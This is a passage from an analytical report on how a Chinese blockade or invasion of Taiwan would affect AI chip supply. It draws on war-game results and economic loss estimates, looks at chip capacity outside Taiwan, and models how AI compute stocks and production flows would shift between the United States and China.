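China's options, in order of escalation, were coast-guard boardings, submarines and mines, open attacks at sea, and a wider war. Taiwan could keep its forces near its own coast or send them out to fight. The United States could stay out, escort convoys or strike the Chinese mainland. Each week the staff worked out how many merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity supply and economy.

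They also calculated what would happen if nothing got through. Natural gas would last about ten days, coal seven weeks and oil 20 weeks. Electricity production would fall to 73% of normal in week 3 and to 24% in week 9, when virtually all manufacturing would stop, including chip production. With rationing plans and two extra weeks of fuel, chip output would fall to half in week 12, and most economic activity would shut down in week 18. If Taiwan continues replacing coal and nuclear power with gas and renewables as planned, the collapse would come sooner, with those two points reached in weeks 3 and 7.

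The calculation assumes that Taiwan's last nuclear power plant is still running, but the plant closed in May 2025, removing 6% of the island's electricity capacity. The ordinary case is therefore somewhat too optimistic.

It also depends on CSIS's assumption that Taiwan would protect the power supply to chip and electronics plants until the population's health and safety were at risk. When electricity falls to 40% of normal, the plants keep 56% of their supply, and at 20% they keep 8%. A government might choose differently if a blockade also stopped air freight, because the plants would then be using scarce power to make chips that couldn't be shipped.

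Some ships got through in every game. The table gives the results of five of the games, each played with Taiwan's current preparations.

| China's action | Response | Taiwan's electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Coast guard boards ships | Taiwan's forces stay near its coast | Below half by week 9 |
| Coast guard boards ships | Taiwan attacks the boarding vessels | Lowest point 61%; conditions normal by week 14 |
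| Submarines and mines | Taiwan's forces stay near its coast | About 30% of demand from week 8 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan's forces fight at sea | About 80% of demand for six weeks, a third by week 10 |
| Open attacks at sea | The United States escorts convoys | Falls to 35%, back to 100% by week 20 |

In the first game, China's coast guard and maritime militia stopped so many ships without firing a shot that only 13% arrived. Taiwan refused inspection, and its power supply suffered nearly as much as under a total blockade. Whether the chip plants keep running during a coast-guard operation therefore depends a good deal on whether Taiwan lets ships submit to inspection. If it does, the plants keep working but China controls what leaves, whereas if it refuses, power cuts would start after about two months.

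Taiwan could also open fire, as in the second game, when its navy and air force destroyed hundreds of Chinese vessels in a few weeks. China then had to give up or send its own navy. Taiwan could not cope with submarines and mines on its own. Better preparation kept its electricity at about three-quarters of demand for 20 weeks, but more than 1,000 merchant ships were lost, and by then Taiwan had 26 left.

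American convoys restored supplies, but each side lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. Deaths on both sides totaled about 2,500 when China used submarines and mines and Taiwan fought back alone, and about 34,000 in a wider war. Two of the five free games ended with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. Five games are far too few to estimate how likely escalation is, but they suggest that a scenario in which a blockade does not escalate needs a reason for both sides to hold back.

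The games cannot show when a blockade would end. CSIS stopped its games at 20 weeks and set no conditions for victory, because the outcome depends on which side gives in. *Deterrence Failure in a Cross-Strait Conflict* (Boyd, Gady and Nouwens, 2023) describes a workshop at the International Institute for Strategic Studies where experts discussed a hypothetical blockade in 2027, which China orders after one of its aircraft carriers mysteriously sinks off Taiwan. They agreed that there had not been enough research on how long the island could hold out.

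Still, the figures allow a rough estimate for compute. If an absolute blockade lasted 20 weeks, Taiwan were no better prepared than now, and the plants needed three months to restart, they would lose 12 weeks of production during the blockade and 13 after it, almost half a year's output. Chips made in the first eight weeks would arrive late but not be lost. If every AI chip came from Taiwan and the world's stock would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold over the year, the stock would end the year about 30% smaller than without the blockade.

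### The 2023 invasion games

Before the blockade study, the same team ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023). They played a base case, pessimistic and optimistic variants, a scenario in which Taiwan fights alone, and an extreme case called Ragnarok. The games were set in 2026, and each turn covered three and a half days, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, a newsletter. Most games covered three to four weeks of simulated time.

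In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the Chinese landing, but according to CSIS they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. China also lost heavily.

The team mainly looked at whether Taiwan stayed autonomous, and a successful defence by that measure still left the island's economy devastated. For the chip supply, who wins may matter less than where the fighting takes place. Vermilion China estimates that China could overwhelm Taiwan in possibly less than ten weeks if its fleet kept landing fresh troops. Either way, the fighting would be over within a few months, while a wrecked plant would take years to replace.

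### What the economic models count

In December 2022 the Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that a blockade of Taiwan without lethal force would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk in a year, about 2% of the world's output. Cancian, who reviews such estimates, notes that Rhodium's analysts called this figure a minimum. It leaves out much of the knock-on damage, and most macroeconomic models are built around changes in demand, so they poorly represent the sudden loss of a part that nobody else makes.

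Bloomberg's 2024 estimates were much higher. A blockade that the United States answers with sanctions would cost the world $5 trillion in a year, and a war with American intervention about $10 trillion. The February 2026 update raises the estimate for a war to $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output, which is more than the world lost to the pandemic or the 2007–09 financial crisis.

| First-year loss of output | War | Year-long blockade |
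|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

In a war, South Korea would lose 23% of its output, Japan 14.7%, the European Union 10.9%, India 8% and the United Kingdom 6.1%. The Taiwanese figure in the war column is an assumption that Bloomberg Economics based on losses in other modern conflicts.

Most of these numbers depend on chip supply. Bloomberg Economics assumes that industries cut production in proportion to the chips they lose, since a car can't be finished without its chips. In a blockade, output of advanced electronics falls by 60%, and output of goods that use older chips, such as cars and home electronics, falls by 30%. In a war, China also stops exporting chips, and shipping disruption and export controls hamper plants elsewhere. Output outside China then falls by 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for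 other chip-using industries. China's manufacturers lose 30% of their chips.

The result is sensitive to that assumption. Stockpiles would reduce the losses, though Bloomberg Economics expects inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, a war would reduce world output by more than 15%.

This may help to explain why a 2022 industry study projected an 11% fall in US output, well above Bloomberg's 6.6%. In the extreme case, the world's loss rises from 9.6% to 15%. If the American loss rose in the same proportion, it would be about 10%. An estimate of 11% is therefore roughly what one would expect if the study assumed that factories could hardly work around missing chips. Factories did work around some missing chips during the pandemic, but those shortages were far smaller.

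Bloomberg Economics also leaves out Chinese bans on exports of critical minerals and magnets, a crash in AI shares beyond an ordinary market panic, and any attack on the American or Chinese homeland, all of which would make matters worse. When an industry loses both its chips and its customers, the model includes only the larger loss.

The model could overstate China's loss from a blockade because it cuts off Taiwanese chips for everybody, including China. It puts that loss at 8.9%, almost three times America's. But China could exempt its own imports from the blockade, which would reduce its loss without reducing its rivals' losses. Trade experts told the CSIS team that China would hurt itself by stopping trade across the strait, because its factories turn Taiwanese chips into more valuable cars and appliances.

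These estimates count lost production of goods that need chips, such as computers, cars, phones and machines, but they don't measure AI computing capacity. Data centres that already have their chips would keep running in a Taiwan crisis, and planned ones that never received chips would barely affect a year's output. A large fall in GDP and a large fall in AI capacity would probably happen together, but neither can be used to measure the other.

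### Whether China could run the plants

If China successfully invaded Taiwan, it might capture the chip plants intact. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, examine how Taiwan could make the plants useless beforehand. The bluntest option is to blow them up, and some American strategists have suggested threatening this as a deterrent. Yadav and Reason doubt the threat would work, because the Communist Party cares far more about Taiwan than about its chips. Destroying the plants would also wreck Taiwan's economy, let Beijing claim that it had tried to save the industry, and weaken one American motive for defending the island.

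Quiet sabotage is more plausible. A little contamination of the mirrors or lasers in an extreme ultraviolet machine would disable it. Engineers could also spoil the photomasks, the plates that carry each chip's pattern. Timing would be difficult, because if Taiwan acts early and then wins, it will have crippled its own industry, but if it waits too long, Chinese troops may already be inside the factories. Yadav and Reason suggest waiting until defeat is near. They also note that engineers at the factories might decide for themselves, whatever their government wanted.

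Disabling the machines remotely would ease the timing problem, because nobody would have to be in the building and the owner could wait until the plant had changed hands. But this requires a working connection, and Bloomberg Economics expects China to open an attack by severing cables or launching cyberattacks. If the machines instead shut down unless they regularly received permission to continue, losing the connection would not prevent the shutdown, but the same attack would stop them while Taiwan still held the plant. Locked machines would also remain intact, and whoever seized them might eventually unlock them.

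Evacuating engineers would deny China expertise that it could not gain by capturing the plants, because much of the skill in chipmaking is hard to write down. TSMC had around 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason wrote, so Taiwan would have to choose a small group and get them to Japan or South Korea. Its defence would have to hold long enough for them to leave, and plants that may still be earning money for the war would lose their best people. Engineers from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, might be able to replace some of them. If Taiwan won, some of the evacuees might prefer to stay abroad.

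Even if all these measures failed, China would struggle to run captured plants. According to Yadav and Reason, TSMC's lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them. ASML is already barred from selling its most advanced machines to China, and it would be very unlikely to send spare parts and technicians to an occupied plant. The plants would also need imported helium and, for any AI chips, Korean memory.

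China would also need chip designs made for TSMC's process. The photomasks for Nvidia's chips might be in the captured plant, which is a good reason to destroy them before China takes it.

Yadav and Reason doubt that the rest of the world would keep up broad sanctions against China. China held about $3.2 trillion in foreign reserves and could seize foreign investments worth roughly $2.1 trillion, and Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Thailand did not join the sanctions even against Russia, a much easier target. Cutting off a chip plant's supplies would take much narrower measures, because a handful of governments control the essential machines and their spare parts, and they already restrict sales to China. They could probably maintain such an embargo for years.

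Production at a captured plant would most likely decline, starting with the most advanced lines. China would have every reason to keep older lines running and might manage it for some, but it could not count on taking over TSMC's output of AI chips. A negotiated unification would instead leave the staff and machines in place, though Bloomberg Economics notes that Washington might still extend its export controls to the island.

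### From twenty months to more than a decade

Estimates of how long the chip supply would take to recover range from about 20 months to more than a decade, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about what would survive the conflict.

If the plants survive a blockade undamaged, recovery can begin as soon as the blockade ends. Bloomberg Economics expects that restarting exports could still take months if the plants have stood idle for lack of materials.

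Twenty months is too short to build new plants from nothing, since even one takes three to five years when TSMC's engineers are available and suppliers deliver on time. The figure makes sense only if most of the buildings, machines and engineers survive, or if plants already under construction elsewhere make up part of the loss.

Replacing all the plants would take longer than replacing one, because the new plants would all need the same scarce resources at once. Cancian reports that building comparable plants outside Taiwan could take a decade. Yadav and Reason estimate that TSMC has half of all ASML's lithography machines. If ASML could build a tenth of the world's current number each year, replacing TSMC's would take five years even if no other customer received any, and the new plants would still have to ramp up production. The loss of experienced engineers would add to the delay, so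 a decade or more seems plausible.

If an invasion badly damages the plants, three to five years is therefore close to the minimum recovery time. A scenario in which chip supply returns to normal after 20 months assumes, perhaps implicitly, that the plants survived largely intact. Even a return to pre-war output would leave supply far below its earlier trend, because deliveries of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. An industry that regained its pre-war output after three years would supply only about a sixteenth of what that trend implies, although growth might well have slowed by then without a war.

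## The chip plants that would remain if Taiwan stopped producing

If a war or blockade closed Taiwan's plants for years, new AI chips would have to come from China or from plants in the United States and allied countries. The allied plants are large, but few of them can deliver a finished AI chip without first sending it to Taiwan. China has its own complete supply chain, but it is smaller and short of memory. A rough calculation for 2027 puts output at about 1 to 4 million H100-equivalents a year from the allied plants and 0.3 to 1.6 million from China's.

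### Wafers from Arizona, Japan, Samsung and Intel

TSMC's first plant in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. In January, TSMC (2026) told investors that the plant's defect rate was almost the same as in Taiwan. The plant makes Blackwell processors for Nvidia and chips for AMD and Apple, according to BOL News' *Trump to headline TSMC's next expansion Phoenix operations event in Arizona*.

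TSMC's second Arizona plant will start volume production at 3 nanometres in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment will start arriving at the third plant in September 2027. The second plant will need about nine months to go from equipment arrival to production, so the third could start production around the middle of 2028.

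| Site | What it makes | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first plant | 4 nm wafers | Late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second plant | 3 nm wafers | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third plant | 2 nm class wafers | About mid-2028, at the second plant's pace |
| TSMC Japan, second plant | 3 nm wafers | 2028 |
| GlobalFoundries, New York | Interposers for CoWoS | First half of 2028 |
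| Terafab, Texas | Chips for Elon Musk's companies | Second half of 2028 (target) |
| TSMC Texas (proposed) | 2 nm class wafers or better | 2031 |

The later dates are less certain. TSMC will build the Japanese plant in phases and only with government support, according to The Tribune's *TSMC plans 3nm semiconductor manufacturing at second Japan factory*. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged considerable uncertainty about Terafab's schedule.

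TSMC does not publish Arizona's capacity. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* uses about 20,000 wafers a month as the benchmark for one module of a modern plant. The first Arizona plant probably has roughly that capacity. About 60 large AI dies fit on a wafer. If 50 of them work, a wafer supplies 25 Blackwell chips, each with two dies and equivalent to about 2.3 H100s. That is about 57 H100-equivalents per wafer, so 20,000 wafers a month would yield about 14 million a year. The plant also has other customers, so AI companies may get closer to 7 million a year.

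Samsung and Intel could add to this. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Taylor, Texas, with Tesla as the first major customer, and that Intel is expanding in Arizona. Neither company publishes its advanced wafer output. But if Taiwan has 62% of the most advanced capacity, as Bloomberg Economics estimates, the remaining 38% would be about 1.4 million of the 3.8 million leading-edge wafers made worldwide in 2025. Even half that number would exceed the roughly 380,000 wafers that the four large AI chip designers used that year. This is a loose estimate because the capacity and wafer figures probably define "advanced" differently.

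Wafers alone would therefore allow a substantial flow of AI chips to continue, provided that AI companies outbid phone and PC makers for them.

### Why Arizona's wafers still need Taiwan

Jacobs points out that Nvidia's first AI wafer from Arizona, which chief executive Jensen Huang celebrated in Phoenix, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. A Blackwell die cannot be used until it is joined to a second die and to memory. If Taiwan stopped producing, Arizona could keep making dies, but they would pile up in storage.

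A quarantine could also trap dies that had already left Arizona for packaging in Taiwan.

TSMC has been slower to build packaging plants than wafer plants in Arizona. In January 2026 it was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant there. In June it signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). TSMC will buy packaging and testing services from Amkor, according to Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026).

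The gap should start to close in 2028. When Amkor broke ground in Arizona in October 2025, it expected to begin production in early 2028. GlobalFoundries plans to start making interposers for TSMC in New York in the first half of that year. Amkor's second phase, which will start in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029, will nearly triple its clean-room space, from 33,000 to 93,000 square metres. High-volume packaging in the United States is therefore more likely around 2030 than in 2028.

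The agreement behind the 2028 date doesn't cover the machines that bond dies and memory to the interposer, or the final assembly and testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*. It applies to CoWoS-S, which uses one continuous silicon interposer, whereas Blackwell uses a later version. GlobalFoundries has yet to show that it can make the very large interposers the biggest chips need.

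Intel could help sooner. Its EMIB-T technology connects dies through small silicon bridges inside the package, so it needs no full interposer. Intel said in July that orders were growing and that it was preparing for customers to increase production in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, welcomed the extra supply. He said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a shortage of packaging was limiting his customers' growth. In October he hinted that TSMC would help any customer whom Intel could not supply, but that backup would be lost if Taiwan stopped producing.

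### How many AI chips the allies could finish

About 16 chips of Blackwell's size fit on one packaging wafer, so a line that handles 1,000 wafers a month can package 192,000 chips a year, or about 440,000 H100-equivalents. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts TSMC's capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. At that rate TSMC could package up to 57 million H100-equivalents a year, although the real figure is lower because it also packages smaller and older chips.

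Nobody publishes a comparable figure for plants outside Taiwan. Intel, Samsung and Amkor all do some advanced packaging, but ASE, the largest independent packaging company, is Taiwanese. A reasonable guess for 2027 is the equivalent of 2,000 to 10,000 wafers a month, or 0.9 to 4.4 million H100-equivalents a year. The upper figure depends on Intel's expansion going well, and it is still only about 8% of TSMC's rate.

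If plants could package 10,000 wafers a month, the chips would need only about 6,400 logic wafers a month, a third of what the first Arizona plant probably makes. So another wafer plant there would not increase the supply of AI chips in the first year of a halt.

Plants outside Taiwan could have much more packaging capacity by 2030. TSMC plans to package 260,000 wafers a month by 2028. If plants outside Taiwan could handle a tenth of that, they would package Blackwell-class chips equivalent to about 11 million H100s a year, and newer chips would raise the total.

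Designers could also avoid advanced packaging for some work. Chips that only run finished models can use the kind of memory used in phones, which doesn't need an interposer. Training large models is much harder without high-bandwidth memory, so these chips would help companies serve customers more than build new models.

### Moving a design to another manufacturer

A company moving a chip from TSMC to Samsung or Intel would have to redo much of the design. The processor's overall plan can stay, but engineers have to lay out the circuits again under the new plant's rules and replace any ready-made blocks, such as on-chip memory and connections to HBM, that exist only for TSMC's process. They usually also make small test chips to learn how the new process behaves.

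The manufacturer then needs a new set of masks, one for each layer of the chip. Engineers test the first chips and often have to correct the design and reorder some masks. The designer must also show that the chip works with its memory and package and survives long use. After that, the plant raises output gradually while it finds and removes the causes of defects.

Wei said in January that a company needs two to three years to learn to use an advanced process fully, and that production takes another one to two years to ramp up. In July he said the whole switch takes about five years. TSMC has an incentive to make leaving sound difficult. His estimates also assume ordinary business conditions, in which a designer starts from nothing and aims for the best possible chip.

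In an emergency, a designer might accept a slower chip, skip some optimisation and pay to run several steps in parallel. Designing a cutting-edge chip would still take a year or longer, and increasing production would take another one to two years, so two to three years is a plausible minimum. Companies that already have designs at Samsung or Intel, as Tesla does, would need less time.

Moving a chip design between two TSMC plants that run the same process is far easier than moving it to a rival's plant, because the design rules stay the same. TSMC's Arizona site would therefore be more useful in a crisis than a rival's plant of equal size. But Arizona's first plant can make only 4-nanometre-class designs, and Nvidia's newer Rubin chips need 3 nanometres. If Taiwan stopped producing in early 2027, American production would go back to Nvidia's older Blackwell chips until the second Arizona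 plant had ramped up.

TSMC's Arizona plants would also have to operate and replace damaged masks without support from headquarters. Most of the company's process engineers are in Taiwan. TSMC's application for a Texas site includes a mask shop inside the plant, which Tom's Hardware interprets as a sign that the plant is meant to operate independently.

### What a wider war would threaten

The allied estimate assumes that shipments of Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM) continue. If Taiwan alone stopped producing, HBM would quickly go from scarce to plentiful, because SK Hynix and Samsung would have far more than the remaining packaging lines could use. If the war reached South Korea, the allied flow could fall close to zero. Micron, the only other large HBM maker, produces much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

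South Korea could suffer even if it stayed out of the war. Its power stations burn imported fuel, which arrives on ships that pass near the likely battlefield. Samsung's largest memory complex is in Pyeongtaek, which also hosts one of the biggest American bases abroad.

Samsung and SK Hynix also run some of their biggest plants in China (Tom's Hardware, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, 2026). Beijing could seize or close these plants, which make ordinary memory. Losing them would raise the price of ordinary memory and push both companies to switch production lines from HBM back to it.

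TSMC's Japanese plants are on Kyushu, the closest of Japan's main islands to Taiwan, and Chinese missiles hit Japan in some of the CSIS blockade war games. Japan also supplies special chemicals and the light-sensitive coatings that every advanced plant uses, according to *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026). If those shipments stopped, the Arizona plants would stop production when their stocks ran out.

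China could also hurt distant plants through trade. TSMC is in early talks with suppliers about equipment with fewer rare-earth parts, in case China restricts exports.

China's own plants would not be safe either, because American missiles hit the mainland in the same war games. SMIC has advanced lines in Shanghai, where ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is building a large plant.

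### What China could make by itself

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC manufactures them. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which takes longer and ruins more chips. The *Financial Times* reported in early 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips were usable, up from 20% a year earlier.

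Bloomberg News reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across all its AI chips. A 910C contains two dies and counts as about 0.8 H100-equivalents, so at that rate 1.6 million dies would provide about 640,000 H100-equivalents.

Later announcements are consistent with a flow of that size. By September 2026 Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, systems that link many chips into one machine, to more than 370 customers, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) says they use the 910C. Huawei did not say how many chips each supernode holds, but its best-known model has 384. If they all have that many, the total is about 384,000 chips, or 0.3 million H100-equivalents.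 That count leaves out chips sold in ordinary servers.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. On Huawei's specifications, a 950DT is equivalent to about half an H100, so the order equals about 80,000 H100s. Huawei has also raised the chip's price by 60%, citing a component shortage, according to Russian press reports. This suggests that demand is well ahead of supply.

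Some of Huawei's past output came from Taiwan. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for intermediaries before the orders were discovered. That would be enough for about a million 910C chips, or 0.8 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's sales in 2025 and 2026 therefore overstate what SMIC can make, and nobody outside Huawei knows how many of these dies are left.

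Memory may limit China more than logic does. No Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, the type that Blackwell uses, to several Chinese designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026. Its HBM3E yield is only 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests the memory performed more like the older HBM3. Since March, Huawei has shipped one chip model with 112 GB of HBM that it designed itself, but it hasn't said who makes the memory.

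CXMT's HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, will reportedly handle 30,000 units a month, but the number of chips it could supply depends on whether a unit is a finished stack or a wafer. If it is a stack, the plant could equip only 90,000 chips a year at four stacks each. If it is a wafer holding about 70 stacks before losses, a 25% yield would give about 17 good stacks per wafer, and the plant could equip about 1.6 million chips a year. The HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the American ban would temporarily cover part of any gap.

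Huawei could produce about 0.3 million to 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2027. The low estimate assumes that memory supply limits Huawei to half of the 1.6 million dies it planned for 2026, at 0.4 H100-equivalents each. The high estimate assumes that Huawei makes twice the planned number and that each die matches the newer Ascend 950, at about 0.5. The Ascend 960, which Huawei has brought forward to early 2027, should double the speed of each chip and could raise the total further, but only if SMIC can make it in quantity. Other Chinese designers would add little because they compete for much of the same wafer and memory supply.

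A halt in Taiwan would not stop SMIC's chip production, but a war might gradually reduce it. SMIC relies on imported machines and, like a captured Taiwanese plant, would probably lose access to foreign spare parts and technicians. Stocks of parts could keep its production lines running for a while. Its chips are also a poor substitute for Nvidia's in training AI models, since leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia chips for this.

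The two ranges overlap, so in a good year for Huawei and a bad one for Intel, China would make more AI computing power than the United States and its allies. That never came close to happening while Taiwan was producing chips.

### Paying for plants outside Taiwan

The US government has used money and threats to move chipmaking to the United States. Companies can claim a tax credit of 35% of their spending on a plant if they begin construction before the end of 2026. TSMC could receive up to $7.9 billion for its proposed $22.6 billion Texas plant, far more than the $354 million tax break it is seeking from the local school district. TSMC's application lists a 2027 construction start, so the company would have to begin some work early to qualify for the credit.

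Jacobs reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants to move about 40% of Taiwan's chip production to the United States. He has told companies to buy half their chips from American plants or pay a 100% tariff on imports that do not comply. Under the January 2026 trade terms with Taiwan, a Taiwanese company building an American plant can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff, and 1.5 times once the plant is finished. Taiwanese companies also promised large investments, and their government pledged $250 billion in credit guarantees.

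In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei gave no firm schedule for the new money. He attributes the expansion mainly to demand from American customers, though he also credits government support. Demand would explain much of the growth, since TSMC is also building as fast as it can in Taiwan.

The results fall well short of Lutnick's goal. TSMC has 13 plants under way in Taiwan and five or six abroad, so about 30% of its new plants are overseas, and not all of those are in the United States. It expects Arizona to hold about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below once the site is complete, but has given no completion date. Jacobs expects the United States to account for only about 10% of the world's chip output in 2030.

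Taiwan's government has long expected TSMC to keep its newest process at home, and in late 2025 officials discussed a rule that would hold foreign plants two generations behind. The rule would have little effect in Texas because of TSMC's schedule. The company started 2-nanometre production in Taiwan in 2025 and plans to start A14, the next full generation, in 2028, three years before the Texas plant would open. If Taiwan stopped producing in 2027, the foreign plants' lag would matter less than packaging, because a 4-nanometre plant can still make Blackwell chips.

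Critics doubt that relocation makes the United States safer. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that TSMC's investment gives Washington a larger economic stake in Taiwan and could draw it into a war. But a working plant in Arizona reduces that stake by making a war less damaging to American industry. Pham and Scholten think Taiwan's protection comes from TSMC's dependence on Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, a dependence that would remain wherever the company built its next plant.

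Relocation costs TSMC fairly little. It expects its foreign plants to reduce its gross margin, now about 66%, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later. The gap that matters most for AI, chip packaging, would cost even less to close. Amkor's whole Arizona packaging campus will cost about $12 billion, less than 5% of what TSMC has committed to the state. Until 2030, that campus could do more for the supply of AI chips in a crisis than several new wafer plants.

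## Existing chips against new production: who leads after a halt

If Taiwan stopped producing AI chips at the start of 2027, the remaining plants in America, allied countries and China might add 3 or 4 million H100-equivalents in the first year. The world will have about 50 million by then. For the first few years, the computing capacity of companies and countries would therefore depend much more on the chips they already owned than on the new ones they could get.

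### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70% of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their share was 63% in early 2024, so ownership has become more concentrated as the stock has grown.

| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
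|---|---|---|
| The five hyperscalers together | about 14 | 71% |
| Google alone | about 5 | 25% |
| Meta alone | 2.3 | about a tenth |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | just over 1 | just over 5% |
| Chips smuggled into China | 0.66 | 3% |

Smaller cloud companies own most of the remaining seventh or so, some of them as part of "sovereign AI" projects backed by governments in Canada, France and elsewhere.

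Nvidia does not publish how many chips each customer buys, but it tells investors that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against their capital spending. For example, analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. Epoch AI raised that share to about 13% for 2025, because otherwise Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget while Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI also credits Google and Amazon with the chips they design for themselves.

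The figures are rough. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most 90% intervals is about twice the bottom, and the interval for Google's own chips, the largest part of its stock, runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The ranking of the owners is somewhat more certain than the totals, because an error in Nvidia's overall sales would move most of them up or down together. H100-equivalents are also a better measure of capacity for training models than for serving users, where memory matters more.

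Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million chips were running at the end of 2025, depending on how long installation took. If production had halted then, the other 4 to 8 million could still have been installed, which would have softened the effect.

### The American and Chinese stocks

National shares of AI compute differ slightly depending on whether they are counted by owner or by location, because American companies run data centres abroad and foreign companies run some in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The earlier *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) gave the United States 75% and China 15%, but only of the computing power in its own dataset of large clusters.

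The 10% for China roughly agrees with the ownership figures. Chinese companies officially owned just over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including about 400,000 in Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000, for a total of about 1.7 million, or 9% of the world's total. The smuggled amount could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. At the high end, smuggled chips would make up 60% of China's compute.

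China may have somewhat more than this, because Huawei is the only Chinese designer Epoch AI counts. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chipmakers together delivered 1.65 million AI processors, though it is unclear how many H100s they equal.

If the halt begins in January 2027, another year of 2.6-fold growth raises the total from 20 million to about 52 million. Applying the location shares to a rounded 50 million gives the United States 36 million and China 5 million, a ratio of about 7 to 1.

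The figure of 5 million for China is probably too high, since China would have had to add more than 3 million during 2026. Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year, according to Epoch AI, and that amounts to well under a million. Sales of Nvidia's H200 to China began months after Washington approved them, and only for certain institutions and uses. A stock of 3 million may be more accurate, but the larger number allows a more cautious test of how long the American lead would last.

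### How long a follower needs to catch up

Next year's stock equals this year's, less the chips that fail or retire, plus the new ones that arrive. If *w* is the share lost each year, which can be called wear, and *F* is the flow, then

next year's stock = (1 − *w*) × this year's stock + *F*.

If chips do not wear out, the number of years the follower needs to catch up is the gap in existing chips divided by the gap in new chips received each year. Suppose the leader has 100 units and receives 10 a year, while the follower has 15 and receives 20. The gap of 85 shrinks by 10 a year, so the follower needs 8.5 years. If the follower received no more each year than the leader, it would never catch up.

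The follower catches up much sooner if its flow grows. If the flow rises by 50% at the end of each year, the follower receives 20, 30 and 45 units in the first three years, which brings it to 110 against the leader's 130. In the fourth year it receives 67.5 units and closes the gap by 57.5 a year, so it draws level after about three years and four months. If its flow rose smoothly through each year, it would draw level in just under three years.

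Wear also helps the follower, because the same percentage removes more chips from the larger stock. At 10% a year, the leader loses 10 units and receives 10, so its stock stays at 100. The follower's stock climbs towards 200, the point at which a 10% loss would equal its flow, and passes 100 after about 5.8 years. The general formula, with *G* for the gap in stocks and *D* for the gap in flows, is

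time = ln(1 + *wG*/*D*) / −ln(1 − *w*).

At 20% wear it gives about 4.5 years.

If a halt lasts long enough, the ratio of the two chip stocks approaches the ratio of the two flows of new chips, whatever the stocks were at the start. A large initial stock therefore keeps the leader ahead for longer, and how much longer depends mostly on how much larger the follower's flow is and how fast it grows.

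### The same calculation for the United States and China

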